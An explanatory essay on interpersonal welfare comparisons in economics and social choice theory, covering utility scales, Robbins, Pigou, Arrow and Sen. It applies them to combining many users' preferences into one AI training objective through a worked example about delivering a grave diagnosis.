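# Comparing welfare between people when many people's values are combined into one AI objective

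## The problem of adding up different people's preferences

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a claim that one person is better off than another, or that one person gains more from a change than another loses. Economists and moral philosophers have long needed such comparisons because most public decisions help some people and harm others. AI developers now need them too. They train a system to raise a score, called its objective, and a system with many users often has one objective for all of them. When users want different things, that objective has to favour some over others. Choosing well seems to require knowing who has more at stake, and economists have argued since the 1930s about whether that question has an answer.

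Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment becomes a problem of social choice once a system's decisions affect more than one person. Social choice theory studies how groups make decisions. Its basic object is the aggregation rule, which combines many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or objective.

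Language model training already includes a rule for combining people's preferences. Developers show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, to predict the annotators' choices (usually with a statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model), and train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors in judging a shared truth. That paper and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) both note that if annotators actually want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences.

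### Three people and a diagnosis

Health questions show the difficulty. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million regular users and that one in four of them asked about healthcare every week. Some of those people will be asking about a serious illness.

Patients disagree about how they want doctors to tell them bad medical news. Almost all the blood-cancer patients in *Italian onco-haematological patients’ preferences in bad news communication* wanted to know the truth, but more of them wanted doctors to tailor it rather than give it in full when the subject was prognosis. Most participants in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural context, wanted the doctor to begin with "Allah's will" and a structured introduction to the disease, and very few favoured direct disclosure. The older patients and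 caregivers in a pilot study, *How Do Patients with Life-Limiting Illness and Caregivers Want End-Of-Life Prognostic Information*, wanted to be told everything, including how long the patient was likely to live. These studies cover doctors and particular groups of patients, so they are weak evidence about what users want from an AI assistant, but they do show that people facing similar news want to hear it differently. Counting patients also doesn't show how much each of them would mind hearing the news in a way they didn't want.

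Suppose an assistant must use the same approach with everyone who asks about a grave diagnosis. It can be frank and give the outlook at once, with survival figures. It can be gentle, explaining the disease first and coming to the outlook slowly. Or it can refer the person to a doctor and let the doctor give the news. Priya prefers the frank answer, then the gentle one, then the referral. Tom and Wei rank them in the opposite order. A real assistant could vary its approach from user to user, but the example rules that out to make the conflict easy to see.

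### Rankings and ordinal utility

So far, Priya has a preference ranking, which orders the options from most to least preferred. Decision theorists usually require a ranking to be complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness is the more doubtful requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, where a reasonable person might have no ranking.

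A utility function gives each option a number so that option A has a higher number than option B exactly when the person prefers A to B. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has infinitely many such functions. Priya's utilities for frank, gentle and refer could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally 1,000, 2 and 1. Economists call utility ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters. Any change to an ordinal utility function that keeps this order represents the person's preferences equally well.

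Ordinal utilities only rank options, so adding or averaging them gives unreliable comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with averages using two coin flips, one between options with utilities 2 and 4 and one between options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first coin flip looks better. If the 5 is changed to 10, the four options keep their order, so the new numbers are just as correct. But the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second coin flip looks better.

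### Measuring strength with gambles

Cardinal utility also records how large the differences between options are, so one can say, for instance, that the step from refer to gentle is half as big for Priya as the step from gentle to frank. The difficulty is finding a fact about Priya that would make such a statement true. Frank Ramsey found one in 1926 in the risks that a person is willing to take, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of this approach in 1944.

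The method starts by giving the worst option the number 0 and the best option the number 1. For Priya, refer gets 0 and frank gets 1. To place the gentle answer between them, offer her a choice between the gentle answer for certain and a gamble that yields the frank answer with some probability p and the referral otherwise. At p = 1/2 she takes the gamble. At p = 1/5 she takes the gentle answer. Suppose that at p = 1/3 she does not care which she gets. Then the gentle answer must be worth as much to her as the gamble, and the gamble is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances:

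u(gentle) = 1/3 × u(frank) + 2/3 × u(refer) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3.

On both Tom's and Wei's scales, the referral is 1 and the frank answer is 0. If Tom is indifferent between the gentle answer and a gamble with a 60% chance of the referral and a 40% chance of the frank answer, the gentle answer is 0.6 on his scale. If Wei is indifferent when the chance of the referral is 40%, the gentle answer is 0.4 on his.

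The method also covers options outside the original range, because 1 was just the label for the best option on the first list. Suppose Priya likes a new answer even more than the frank one. If a gamble with an even chance of the new answer or the referral is worth as much to her as the frank answer for certain, the new answer's utility is 2. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out this calculation.

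Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences over gambles meet certain conditions ranks those gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, which means that for any option ranked between two others, the person finds some gamble between those two equally good. Finally, they must satisfy independence, which means that if the person likes A at least as much as B, mixing the same chance of some third thing into both must not reverse that. A further, technical condition treats a gamble whose prizes are other gambles as one simple gamble with the same overall chances.

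The numbers that result are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and they are fixed except for the zero point and the unit. If u represents Priya's preferences, so does

u′ = a × u + b

for any positive number a and any number b. Temperature has the same freedom. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. "Twice as hot" is therefore an accident of the scale. Whether one rise in temperature is bigger than another is a real fact, and comes out the same on both scales. Going back to the 0-to-1 form is always possible, as *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows: subtract the worst option's number from all the others, then divide by whatever the best option now has.

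### What happens when the numbers go into a sum

The obvious way to combine three utility functions into one objective is to add them. The table gives one set of numbers that fits the three people's gambles above. For example, Priya's 30, 10 and 0 are her 1, 1/3 and 0 multiplied by 30.

| | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Wei | 0 | 4 | 10 |
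| Total | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Total after dividing Priya's numbers by 3 | 10 | 13.3 | 20 |

The frank answer has the highest total, 30 against 20 for each of the others. If we divide Priya's numbers by 3, they become 10, 3.3 and 0. They still represent the same preferences, because she ranks the three answers as before and is still indifferent between the gentle answer and a one-in-three chance of the frank one. But the totals are now 10, 13.3 and 20, so the assistant should refer everyone to a doctor.

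The frank answer has the higher total if Priya's top number is above 20, and the referral does if it is below 20. No choice Priya could make, between answers or between gambles on answers, would show which side of 20 her number belongs on. Moving her zero point, however, doesn't change the ranking, because adding 100 to each of her numbers adds 100 to every total.

If the 30 means that the answer matters three times as much to Priya as to Tom, perhaps because she has decisions to make while she still can, then the first total is right and the majority of two should give way to her. But if somebody just wrote her utilities on a longer scale, that choice is the only reason she wins.

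The Pareto principle needs no such information. It holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should too. It can't rank the three ways of answering, since Priya disagrees with Tom and Wei about every pair, but it applies to more comparisons once lotteries count as options. Suppose the developers draw lots for the assistant's policy, with a 36 percent chance of frank and a 64 percent chance of refer. Priya's expected utility is 10.8, against 10 from the gentle answer. Tom and Wei each get 6.4, against 6 and 4 from the gentle answer. All three therefore prefer the lottery to the gentle answer, whatever units their utilities are measured in. So the gentle answer, which looks like the natural compromise, can never have the highest total, however the three people's utilities are rescaled. The lottery's total would always be higher, and because that total is a weighted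 average of the totals for frank and refer, at least one of those must also be higher than the gentle answer's.

That argument relied only on how strongly each person feels about the gentle answer relative to their own best and worst answers. To choose between the frank answer and the referral, we also have to compare how strongly different people feel.

### Two questions

The example raises two separate questions. Can anyone measure how strong a preference is within one person? And can anyone compare strengths between people?

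Gambles are the standard way to measure preferences, but they have known weaknesses. Many people violate the independence condition. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 replaced by a 66 percent chance of nothing in both, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to also prefer the 34 percent chance of $2,400. No von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function fits both preferences.

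Theorists also disagree about what the numbers measure when they do exist. Someone who feels that the gentle answer lies exactly halfway between the other two, but who hates taking chances, might demand a 70 percent chance of the best answer before giving up the gentle one. The method would then record the gentle answer's value as 0.7, although the person feels it is 0.5. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts how Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, warned against confusing gamble-based utility with the older idea of utility in situations without risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow went further and called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". In 1936, however, Franz Alt proposed a way to build cardinal utility without gambles. Still, anyone who infers strength of feeling from a person's choices between gambles is making an assumption about that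 person's attitude to risk.

Even a perfect cardinal utility function for everyone would not settle how to compare welfare between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Both are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. On a scale from 0 to 1, their utilities are identical. But the options might range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them, and only from quite bad to bad for the other. Their preferences over every gamble would still be the same, so preferences alone cannot show whose holiday matters more.

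Anyone can work out how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by putting a thermometer of each kind in the same freezing water, then the same boiling water, and comparing the readings. But R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people's utilities can both measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026) start from that remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They define utilities as comparable when they are in a common unit of measurement, and study when such a unit exists, so economists have not settled the question.

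Whether utility is ordinal or cardinal is a separate question from whether it can be compared between people, but writers often use "ordinal" to mean that nobody can compare people and "cardinal" to mean that everyone's utility comes in the same unit. Arrow rejected both cardinal utility and comparisons between people. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes, he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" and added that measuring one individual's utility has no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons either. But a person can accept one and reject the other. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, for example, are cardinal but have no common unit. Somebody might also make a purely ordinal comparison between people, being sure that Tom, left alone at night with a bare survival figure, is worse off than Priya, who has a referral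 and an appointment the next morning, while doubting that "how much worse" means anything.

If an AI developer asks annotators "how much better is it?" instead of "which answer is better?", they can report that the gentle answer is a third of the way up Priya's scale and six tenths of the way up Tom's. But the developer still doesn't know how long Priya's scale is relative to Tom's, and in the example the choice between frank and refer depends on that.

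## Why economists stopped comparing welfare between people

Early in the twentieth century, most English economists freely compared people's satisfactions, and many used the comparisons to argue for redistributing income. By the 1950s, most economists thought such comparisons had no place in economics. The arguments that changed their minds were mainly about evidence, and some are much better than others.

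### The case for redistribution

Utilitarians hold that the right policy is the one that produces the most total happiness, so they have to add up different people's happiness. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, mostly did this without reservation. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his view that the richer of two people is happier, but by less than the difference in their wealth would suggest. Bentham also had doubts. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes a passage in which Bentham wrote that one man's happiness will never be another's, and "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

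Later utilitarians based a case for redistribution on marginal utility, the extra satisfaction someone gets from one more unit of a good or income. They assumed that it diminishes, so each extra pound is worth less to a person than the one before. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou argued that moving income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He concluded that the transfer must raise total satisfaction, as long as it doesn't shrink the country's total income.

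Suppose a man's first £100 gives him 10 units of satisfaction, his second £100 gives him 6 and his third gives him 3. If someone with £300 gives £100 to someone who has £100, the giver loses 3 units and the receiver gains 6. But if the giver gets three times as much satisfaction from every pound as the receiver does, he loses 9 units and the transfer lowers total satisfaction. The words "of similar temperament" rule this out by assumption.

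Pigou conceded that if the rich were inherently better at turning income into satisfaction, the case for transfers would be seriously doubtful. He was less worried about differences that come from upbringing. People who have long been poor may spend a sudden windfall badly, he argued, but they or their children will learn to enjoy a higher income if it lasts. This argument doesn't apply to inborn differences. Francis Edgeworth, a utilitarian economist who even proposed a unit of pleasure, believed that some people had a greater capacity for happiness than others, and Drakopoulos notes that this kept him from concluding that equal incomes would maximise welfare. Both economists accepted comparisons of welfare between people, but they could still disagree about the most important fact, how much people differ in their capacity for happiness, and neither had a way to measure it.

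### Jevons and the closed mind

William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of marginal utility theory, denied in 1871 that anyone could measure and compare the susceptibility of different minds. One mind, he wrote, might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. As with Priya's numbers, nobody would ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same "in all directions". *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) reprints the passage.

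Jevons added that economists had no need to compare minds, because a person weighs his own motives only against each other. That is reasonable when explaining what people buy, but it doesn't help someone setting a tax, who has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Ordinary people also make such comparisons. Levy and Peart point out that the economist Philip Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about making them scientifically, yet the people in Wicksteed's models easily compare their own satisfactions with other people's.

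### Demand without quantities of satisfaction

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in 1934, showed that economists could explain buying and selling without measuring satisfaction.

Imagine a shopper who would give up as many as three apples for one more loaf of bread, when a loaf costs the same as two apples. She buys more bread and fewer apples. As her bread piles up, she is willing to give up fewer apples for the next loaf, and she stops when she would give up exactly two. To predict this, an economist needs only her ranking of different baskets of bread and apples. In the older theory, the number of apples she would give up for a little more bread is a ratio of marginal utilities:

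marginal utility of bread ÷ marginal utility of apples.

If we replace her utility function u with any smoothly increasing function f(u), the ranking stays the same. Both marginal utilities are multiplied by the same factor, f′(u), which cancels out of the ratio. So we can't tell from her purchases which function is right.

The same freedom undermines diminishing marginal utility. If a man's utility from income is the square root of his income, each extra pound adds less than the last. If we square that function, each pound adds the same amount, yet both functions rank incomes identically. An economist who accepts only rankings can't say that a man's thousandth pound matters less to him than his hundredth, so Pigou's argument fails even before we compare one person with another.

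Drakopoulos quotes Pareto as saying that different people's utilities are heterogeneous quantities and that "we can neither add them together nor compare them". But Pareto was less strict in practice, and assumed the problem solved when he discussed distribution in a collectivist society. Hicks and Allen, whom Levy and Peart quote, expected that the old theory of public finance could come back as a special case based on "a particular ethical postulate". They had shown that demand theory works without comparisons between people, which is a good reason to leave them out of demand theory but isn't evidence that they are impossible.

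### Robbins's argument

Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, made the case that comparing welfare between people is impossible. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) accepted that a person values extra income less as he gets more of it. But he objected to using this to compare different people, as Pigou and others did when they concluded that a rich man's last pound is worth less to him than a poor man's is to the poor man.

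Robbins began with what counts as evidence. He accepted both what people choose and what they say they prefer, though economists often summarise his premise as "choice is the only evidence". If two economists disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another, he wrote, they can ask him, or they can offer him the options and watch what he chooses. Either way, they learn how that one man orders his options.

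Robbins concluded that there was no way to compare different people's satisfactions. Economists might disagree, for example, about whether one man gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than another gets from £2,000. Asking the men wouldn't settle it, because each may insist that his own satisfaction is greater, and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood, he wrote, would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

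Robbins went on to argue that such comparisons belong to ethics. He admitted that people make them every day, but they make them differently in different times and places, which he took as a sign that they rest on convention. He imagined someone from another civilisation who believed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. We could call this view hateful, Robbins wrote, but "we could not refute him". He concluded that saying one man's preference is more important than another's is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science.

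Robbins was right that choices and reports about a person's own ranking don't supply a common unit, and neither do gambles. That nothing else could count as evidence is a stronger claim. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, replied that people are much alike in the features we can test, so they are probably much alike in the ones we can't. He added that everyone is sure other people exist though nobody can prove it, and he put the burden of proof on the doubter.

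Pigou's reply works well against the caste example, because a tenfold difference between two groups with similar bodies and behaviour would need explaining. It is less useful for Priya and Tom, because he claimed only that representative members of large groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and Leeds, get similar satisfaction from similar goods. He said explicitly that he was not claiming this of "any one man and any other". Other critics asked why Robbins trusted introspection about one mind but demanded a stricter test for comparing two. The philosopher Christian List later argued that evidence falls short of theory in much the same way throughout science.

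The weakest step in the argument is from calling these comparisons untestable to calling them ethical. Nobody can now find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but that isn't an ethical question. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Drakopoulos quotes, called comparisons of utility "subjective judgements of fact", which are hard to make precisely but are still about how things are.

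### Meaningless, untestable or a value judgement

Economists have drawn three different conclusions from this argument about claims that compare welfare between people, often without separating them. One example is the claim that Priya would gain more from the frank answer than Tom would lose. The first conclusion is that the claim is meaningless, so no amount of data about Priya and Tom would help. The second is that it is true or false but can't be tested, so a developer could still act on a best guess. The third is that it is a value judgement, a decision to give Priya's wishes more weight, which the developer would have to defend on moral grounds.

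Pareto and Arrow thought that comparisons are meaningless. Robbins's words suggest that he disagreed. In 1932 he wrote that the redistribution argument makes assumptions which nobody can verify, "whether they are true or false", and a meaningless sentence can't be either. In the preface to his second edition, in 1935, he said instead that comparisons involve "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact". Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, notices this shift from convention to value judgement and thinks it misled the next economists, who assumed that their advice would be free of values once they had got rid of comparisons.

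Robbins thought people should keep treating each other as equals. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1938, reprinted 1997), a reply to the Oxford economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical differences between them "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the article at length. Robbins described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and called political calculations that don't treat people as equal "morally revolting" in most cases. He only wanted economists to state their assumption, by saying that a policy raises social welfare if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, rather than simply that it raises social welfare. He thought the justification for assuming equal capacity was "more ethical than scientific".

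Historians disagree about whether Robbins's critics misread him. Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, says that Robbins put policy advice in a separate branch called political economy, where value judgements were welcome and necessary, and that later economists lost this part of his message. Mises Wire makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that Robbins had persuaded the whole profession that comparisons are "meaningless". Scarantino accepts that there was some misunderstanding but also finds a real dispute. Economists such as Harrod knew that they were free to give advice, but they wanted it to carry the authority of science, and Robbins was telling them that it couldn't. The 1938 article supports Colander's account of what Robbins intended, but Harrod's worry was also reasonable, since governments might well listen less to an economist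 who admits that his advice rests on a moral assumption.

### The compensation test

Economists who agreed with Robbins but wanted to give scientific advice needed a standard that didn't compare welfare between people. The safest was the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Very few policies qualify. Harrod's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made food cheaper but land less valuable, so landlords lost. Harrod argued that economists could call repeal a gain for the community only if they treated individuals as in some sense equal.

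In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes without comparing welfare between people. A change passes their test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually pay. Kaldor considered whether they should pay to be a political question on which economists, as economists, had nothing to say.

Suppose a city is thinking of replacing a bus stop with parking spaces. A man who earns $200,000 a year would pay up to $1,000 for the parking. A woman who earns $20,000 would need $600 to make up for losing the bus. The plan passes the test because $1,000 is more than $600. If the man pays her $800, both are better off, and the plan and payment together are a Pareto improvement. If he pays nothing, he gets something worth half a percent of his yearly income and she loses something worth 3 percent of hers.

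Under the test, each dollar of his gain cancels a dollar of her loss, whatever a dollar means to each of them. Pigou would have said that she probably loses more welfare than he gains. If the test only adds up money, not welfare, as a defender can answer, then passing it is no reason to remove the bus stop unless someone also judges that a merely possible payment is good enough. Scarantino recounts that Ian Little made this objection in 1950. Drakopoulos likewise concludes that the test avoids comparing people only when the winners really pay and the losers accept the payment as full compensation.

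Tibor Scitovsky had already found a logical fault in the test in 1941, which is that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose Ann has two loaves of bread and Ben has one cheese under plan X, while Ann has one loaf and Ben has two cheeses under plan Y. Both would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two loaves or two cheeses.

- **Moving from X to Y:** Ann loses a loaf and Ben gains a cheese. Ben could give Ann the extra cheese. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would be back where he started.
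- **Moving from Y to X:** Ben loses a cheese and Ann gains a loaf. Ann could give Ben the extra loaf. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would be back where she started.

So the test recommends leaving X for Y and then leaving Y for X, because each plan produces a different mix of goods, and each mix could be shared out in a way that beats the other plan's actual distribution. Economists amended the test, but Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that it could rank policies only in special cases, and Arrow's theorem soon raised a more general problem for combining rankings. Robbins later judged the effort "largely wasted".

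Many economists continued to reject comparisons anyway. Drakopoulos quotes a 1971 textbook which states that interpersonal comparisons "are not possible", and points out that progressive taxation and national insurance had meanwhile spread, though both are hard to justify without such comparisons. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists still accept Robbins's position.

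### Nero and the burning of Rome

Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) contains a well-known reply to people who reject every comparison. According to legend, the emperor Nero played music while Rome burned. Suppose he enjoyed the fire and everyone else in Rome suffered. Someone who thinks comparisons are impossible can't say that the Romans' total welfare fell, because multiplying Nero's utilities by a big enough number would make his pleasure outweigh all the suffering. Nor can they use the Pareto principle to say that the fire made things worse, because Nero preferred it.

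Most people are sure that total welfare fell, even without an exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other people's pain. If Nero gained 10 units on his scale and 100,000 other Romans each lost 5 on theirs, the total fell unless one of Nero's units is worth at least 50,000 of anyone else's. Sen called this kind of rough knowledge partial comparability. His position, in words that Drakopoulos quotes, involves "neither Pigovian precision, nor Robbinsonian rejection".

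The example is a strong objection to the view that comparisons are meaningless. It is a weaker objection to Robbins, who could have agreed that the fire was a disaster and said that he was making a moral judgement. It also relies on very lopsided numbers. In the three-person example, the frank answer has the highest total only if the distance from worst to best is more than twice as long for Priya as for Tom and Wei. A developer who is confident that Priya's distance is between one and four times as long as theirs still doesn't know which answer to choose.

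### Changing only what nobody opposes

An AI developer who refused to make any comparison of welfare between users, or to use a moral judgement instead, could make only changes that no user opposes. Correcting an out-of-date survival figure would probably qualify. So might a package in which Tom and Wei accept frank answers in return for another feature they want more.

Without such a package, the outcome depends on what the assistant already does. If it gives the frank answer, Priya can block any change. If it refers people to a doctor, Tom and Wei can. If it gives the gentle answer, all three would agree to replace it with the earlier lottery between frank and refer, but any further change would make at least one of them worse off. With hundreds of millions of users, almost any change would draw at least one objection, which is enough to block it. The developer also couldn't use the rule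 to choose the first version's behaviour, because there would be no existing behaviour to keep and any of the three approaches would disappoint somebody.

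## What each kind of measurement allows

A developer who wants to go beyond changes that nobody opposes must assume something about how users' welfare compares. The assumption can be weak, such as that we can tell which of two people is worse off, or strong, such as that we can put a number on every gain and loss. Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* gives a precise way to match assumptions to aggregation rules, and most later work uses his method.

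### Harmless changes to the numbers

Sen's method describes the information in a set of utility numbers by listing the changes to the numbers that would preserve it. For example, dividing Priya's numbers by 3 loses no information if they record only her preferences over answers and gambles. If they also record how much more or less the answers matter to her than to Tom, the division loses that comparison.

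An acceptable rule must produce the same combined ranking before and after every harmless change. Otherwise the assistant's behaviour would depend on how somebody happened to write the numbers down. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) describes conditions like this one as making some types of information "inadmissible" in welfare judgements.

Economists use the term "informational basis" for an assumption about which changes to people's utility numbers are harmless. In the table, uᵢ is person i's utility, φ is any increasing function, a is any positive number and b is any number. Each of φ, a and b is the same for everyone unless it has a subscript i, which means it can differ from person to person.

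| What the numbers mean for one person | Separate scales | Linked scales |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Ordinal non-comparability: φᵢ(uᵢ) | Ordinal level comparability: φ(uᵢ) |
| Order and differences | Cardinal non-comparability: aᵢ × uᵢ + bᵢ | Cardinal unit comparability: a × uᵢ + bᵢ |
| | | Full comparability: a × uᵢ + b |
| Order, differences and a real zero | Ratio-scale non-comparability: aᵢ × uᵢ | Ratio-scale comparability: a × uᵢ |

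Arrow assumed ordinal non-comparability, which lets us change each person's numbers separately as long as the numbers stay in the same order. Cardinal non-comparability, which fits von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, also requires us to keep the gentle answer's score at the same fraction of the distance between Priya's lowest and highest scores.

Under ordinal level comparability, the same stretching applies to everyone's numbers. If Tom's number for the frank answer is below Priya's number for the gentle one, it stays below. We can tell that Tom would be worse off, but not by how much. Under cardinal unit comparability, everyone's numbers grow or shrink by the same factor, so if Priya gains three times as much as Tom loses, she still does after the change. But each person's numbers can also move up or down separately, so we can't tell who is better off. Full comparability lets us compare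 both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose. Ratio-scale comparability adds a real zero, such as an agreed norm of welfare, so we can also say that one person is twice as well off as another.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, separates each basis into what the numbers mean for one person and what they mean between people. A developer can move down the table with evidence about each user, but needs evidence about how users compare to move across it.

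### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow asked which rules could turn people's rankings into one combined ranking. He proved that when there are at least three options, no rule meets all of five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have. For three people and three options, with ties allowed, that means 2,197 combinations.
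- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- The Pareto principle: the combined ranking respects unanimous strict preferences.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of frank and refer depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts gentle.

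Majority voting breaks the second condition. It works in the original example because Tom and Wei agree. Suppose instead that Priya ranks the answers frank, gentle, refer; Tom ranks them gentle, refer, frank; and Wei ranks them refer, frank, gentle. Then two of the three prefer frank to gentle, two prefer gentle to refer, and two prefer refer to frank, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

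Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state a simpler version of Arrow's theorem that replaces non-dictatorship with anonymity, a stronger condition under which it makes no difference which person holds which preferences. An example with two people shows why the conditions conflict. From best to worst, Priya ranks three answers frank, gentle, refer, and Tom ranks them refer, frank, gentle. They disagree about gentle and refer, so a rule that treats the two people alike, and has no other reason to favour either answer, must call that a tie. They also disagree about refer and frank, so that is a tie too. Gentle must therefore tie with frank. But both people prefer frank to gentle, so the Pareto principle requires the rule to rank frank higher.

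Something has to break those ties, and an obvious candidate is how strongly each person feels. Arrow deliberately left that information out because he thought it was useless unless it could be compared between people.

### Why measured strength isn't enough

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow was right about this. Arrow's impossibility result still holds if we replace ordinal utility with cardinal utility but make no comparisons between people, provided the rule respects independence.

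The proof turns on how few numbers the rule can use. When it ranks frank against gentle, independence limits it to two numbers for each person. Priya's are 30 and 10. Cardinal non-comparability lets us pick any positive a and any b for her. Choose a = 49.9 and b = −497:

49.9 × 30 − 497 = 1,000

49.9 × 10 − 497 = 2

So for this comparison, 30 and 10 carry the same information as 1,000 and 2. The same trick can turn them into any other pair in the same order. To move two numbers x and y to new values X and Y, as Blackorby and Bossert show, set

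a = (X − Y) ÷ (x − y) and b = Y − a × y.

Because both pairs are in the same order, a is positive, as required. If the person is indifferent, x and y are equal, and adding a constant is enough. Each person has a separate a and b, so we can do this for everybody at once. The only information left is how each person ranks the two options. Arrow's rules use only that ranking, so his theorem applies again.

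The third answer, the referral, still shows the strength of Priya's preferences. The same change moves her number for the referral from 0 to −497, and gentle is still a third of the way from the referral to frank. But *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) points out that measuring one person's strength of preference takes at least three options, and independence forbids using the third. Some rules escape the theorem by giving up independence.

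The trick also needs the freedom to move both the zero and the unit. If each person's zero is a real fact, we can rescale 30 and 10 to 300 and 100 but not to 1,000 and 2. Baccelli points out that we can then use a reasonable rule, multiplying people's utilities together, even though everyone's scale is separate, as long as all the numbers are positive. Suppose each person's real zero lies 10 points below their worst answer. The products are then 4,000 for frank (40 × 10 × 10), 4,480 for gentle (20 × 16 × 14) and 4,000 for refer (10 × 20 × 20), so gentle wins. If we divide Priya's numbers by 4, every product falls to a quarter and gentle still wins. So the rows and columns of the table aren't completely independent. A real zero for each person makes proportional gains comparable between people with no further assumption, but gambles don't supply such a zero.

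### Rules that comparisons make possible

Arrow's impossibility result still holds when utility is cardinal but can't be compared between people, but just being able to say who is better off is enough to escape it, a contrast Sen (1999) called "interesting". The next table treats the numbers from the three-person example as real, comparable welfare levels. Priya with a referral is then as badly off as Tom or Wei with a frank answer, all at 0.

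| Rule | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 0 | 4 | 0 | Level comparisons |
| Sum of welfare | 30 | 20 | 20 | Unit comparisons |
| Sum of square roots of welfare | 5.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 | A ratio scale |

Maximin ranks options by the welfare of whoever is worst off. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of it, though he applied it to resources such as income, not to welfare. Maximin ranks the gentle answer first because it leaves nobody below 4. The frank and refer options tie because the worst-off person is at 0 under both. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the welfare of the second-worst-off person, which puts refer ahead of frank.

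Maximin needs only level comparisons. If we replace everyone's numbers with their square roots, each answer still has the same worst-off person, and gentle still wins. But frank goes from the highest total to the lowest, as the bottom row of the table shows. So a developer who can tell only who is better off than whom has no basis for adding the numbers.

Level comparisons alone don't lead to maximin. A rule could equally follow the best-off person, who does best under frank, or the middle person, who does best under refer, so the three positions give three different answers. Blackorby and Bossert report that under ordinal level comparability, every continuous rule that satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle follows one fixed position. Roberts explains that to select the worst-off position, we must add the moral condition that people with less welfare count for at least as much as people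 with more.

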